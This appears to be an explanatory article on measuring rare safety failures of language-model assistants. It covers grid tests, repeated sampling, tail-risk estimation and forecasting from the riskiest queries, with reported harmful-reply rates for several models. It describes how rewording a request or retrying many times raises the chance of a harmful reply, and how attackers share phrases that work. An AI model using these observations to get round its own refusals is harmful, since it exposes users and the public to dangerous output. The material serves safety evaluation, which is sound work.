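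If someone thinks to add a level for this dictation error, a single run at that level exposes the problem. Without that level, the grid will never include the error, however many runs each cell has. The grid still needs far fewer runs than a random sample if the assistant omits the warning in only a fifth of the affected conversations. For a 95% chance of catching a failure, a random sample then needs about 150,000 conversations, while a grid with the right level needs 14 runs at that level. A grid can therefore check a suspected problem in few runs, but random sampling can find a problem that nobody suspected.

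### Repeating the same prompt

Some failures occur without any unusual condition, in a small share of the replies to an ordinary prompt. A tester can find them by sending the same prompt many times.

In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) adapted this idea from engineers who expose electronics to heat and vibration to bring out faults sooner. The method repeats identical or nearly identical prompts under chosen conditions, such as different sampling temperatures. Broadwater tested GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B on 90 prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories in a safety benchmark. Each model received each prompt 100 times at temperature 0, 50 times at 0.5 and 20 times at 0.8. Another language model judged the replies.

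The paper gives detailed failure rates for two of the models at temperature 0, based on 9,000 replies each:

| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 5.4% | 1.3% |
| Harmful content or no explicit refusal | 19.5% | 1.7% |
| Harmful content, no explicit refusal or gibberish | 19.5% | 7.8% |

Gemma failed between 2.5 and 11 times as often as GPT-OSS, depending on the definition. Broadwater converts the last row into about 19,500 failures per 100,000 queries for Gemma and 7,800 for GPT-OSS. These numbers apply only to queries like the 90 prompts, which came from a benchmark of risky requests. If such requests made up 1% of a company's traffic and Gemma failed on no others, it would produce about 195 failures per 100,000 queries.

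Broadwater also argues that shallow testing hides the difference between the models, because Gemma scored 0.978 and GPT-OSS 0.989 on the same prompts with only three runs each. That test gave 1 point for a safe reply, half a point for a reply that did not clearly refuse, and 0 for a harmful or incoherent one. Scored this way, the label rates from the 100-run test imply averages of about 0.876 for Gemma and 0.924 for GPT-OSS. The number of runs should not change the average except by chance, which is very unlikely to explain Gemma's gap of 0.10. Something else must have differed between the tests.

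More runs reduce the share of prompts with no observed failures, since each run is another chance to fail. But Broadwater's finding that estimates settle after 20 to 50 runs applies to failure rates of several percent. Fifty runs without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 6%.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, went much further and sampled 10,000 replies to each of 313 harmful requests. They compared the results with a single reply at temperature 0:

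| Model | Requests with a harmful single reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column is sensitive to errors by the judge. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, about 63% of requests would appear to fail even if the model never failed. Olmo's figure of 17.9% suggests that such errors were rarer than that, at least for its replies. The column also treats a request that fails once in 10,000 replies the same as one that fails in half of them.

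That many runs take a lot of compute, and *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes direct sampling as infeasible for probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Angell and colleagues reduced the compute needed by sampling from a deliberately less safe version of the model, then weighting each reply by how likely the original model was to write it. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model but use more of their compute on partial replies that seem to be heading towards a failure. Both methods need access to the model's internals.

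The failure rate on one prompt is also a poor guide to the rate on other phrasings. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 write 25 ordinary rewrites of each request, without trying to trick the model. For a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, they estimated Phi-4's probability of a harmful reply at about 1 in a million. For the worst rewrite, which asked how such beliefs could be "most potently spread", the estimate was 19%. Even if the other 24 rewrites never produced a harmful reply, the average over all 25 would be 0.8%, about 8,000 times the estimate for the original.

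### The worst observed cell

A company may want to report the cell in which its assistant did worst, but the failure rate observed there tends to overstate the true rate, because choosing the highest result favours cells that had bad luck. Suppose the true failure rate is 5% in all sixteen cells and each has 100 runs. By chance, some cells will show three failures and others seven or eight, and the highest observed rate will be about 9% on average.

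The remedy is to run that cell again and report only the new results. The new runs did not affect which cell was selected, so their average is not biased upwards. In this example it would be close to 5%.

The experiment can also understate the worst failure rate, because an untested condition may be worse than every tested one. Removing the sampling error does not fix this. The company could rerun its worst cell, correctly report a failure rate of 5% there, and still not know about the dictation error, which has a failure rate of 100%. The lower figure may even make the company more confident that it has seen the worst.

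### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict the worst case among many more queries than they had tested. Their method uses the probability that a reply to a given query fails, which can be informative even if no sampled reply has failed. It works as follows:

1. Estimate the failure probability p for each test query.
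2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln S = a·ψ + b, where S is the share of queries with a higher score.
4. Set S to 1/n. The score that one query in n exceeds is then ψ = −(ln n + b)/a, which the analyst converts back to a probability.

The straight line means that ln p moves towards zero by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. In an invented example with 1,000 test queries, the first two rows come from the test and the last two are forecasts:

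| Number of queries | Failure probability that one query exceeds |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.001% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 1.6% |
| 100,000 | 8.3% |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models, using queries that another model had written to obtain information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. In most tests, a failure meant producing one specific sentence, whose probability they could calculate without sampling. They used at most 1,000 queries to forecast the highest failure probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries.

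The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when predicting 90,000 queries from 900. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been off by far more than a factor of ten. Most of the probabilities were tiny, however, and the average absolute error was less than 2 percentage points.

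A smaller test sampled replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for useful instructions. In some cases, no test query had a failure probability above one half but a later query did. A warning would have mattered most in these cases, and the method predicted 75% of them.

A forecast for the worst query also does not give the total number of failures. If each of a million queries has a failure probability of 1 in 100,000, about ten replies will fail, even though no single query is especially risky. Jones and colleagues therefore forecast this aggregate risk separately.

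The method assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. That held in these experiments because the "deployment" was a larger set of queries from the same generator. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when users change what they ask. Angell and colleagues also report accurate forecasts for unseen queries, but they split their 7,725 rewrites at random. Nearly every request therefore had rewrites in both the test set and the set they were predicting, which made prediction easier than it would be for new requests.

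*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows that both errors that affect the worst observed cell also affect the forecast. Noise in the highest scores usually makes the forecast too high, while a rare kind of input missing from the test set makes it too low. The forecast can also be too high or too low if the true relationship is curved.

A test on real prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, measured the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. One example divided a set of prompts at random into 250 for testing and 2,050 for deployment, and the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60. This example was chosen to illustrate a large error, but it shows that a random sample from the right population can still be too small to represent the riskiest prompts.

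A better formula can't fix the forecast if common inputs carry little information about rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum instead fine-tuned the model so that its highest risks would follow the line more closely. On the toxic prompts, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 3.2 and barely changed the model's other behaviour.

### Natural variation and deliberate search

Natural noise factors, such as slang and typing errors, occur with some frequency in ordinary use. In an adversarial search, a person or program keeps changing the input until the model fails. A successful search proves that the failure exists, but it doesn't show how often users will run into it. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2025) makes the same distinction between finding one bad input and estimating the total probability of all bad inputs.

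Jones and colleagues point out that a search may find an input so strange that no user would write it, or miss a common failure because it changed the wrong part of the input. A search that finds no failures in 10,000 attempts does not support an upper bound of 3/10,000 on the failure rate, because the attempts were not a random sample of real use. Choosing the worst of 25 ordinary rewrites is also a small search, so Phi-4's 19% shows that ordinary wording can cause a serious failure, but not that it usually does.

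The kind of test that matters more depends on who might cause the failure. Someone who asks how to clean a bathroom isn't trying to make the assistant omit the chlorine warning, so the company needs to know how often the assistant omits it by accident. But someone who wants instructions for a weapon can try repeatedly. If each attempt independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds is 63%. An attacker who finds a phrase that works can also share it, and a phrase that had never appeared in traffic may then become common.

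The company can combine the two approaches. If a search finds that the assistant misses the warning when "bleach" becomes "beach", the company can add that error to its next grid and measure the failure rate under each system prompt. It can then count how often the error appears in real conversations, which the search could not measure.
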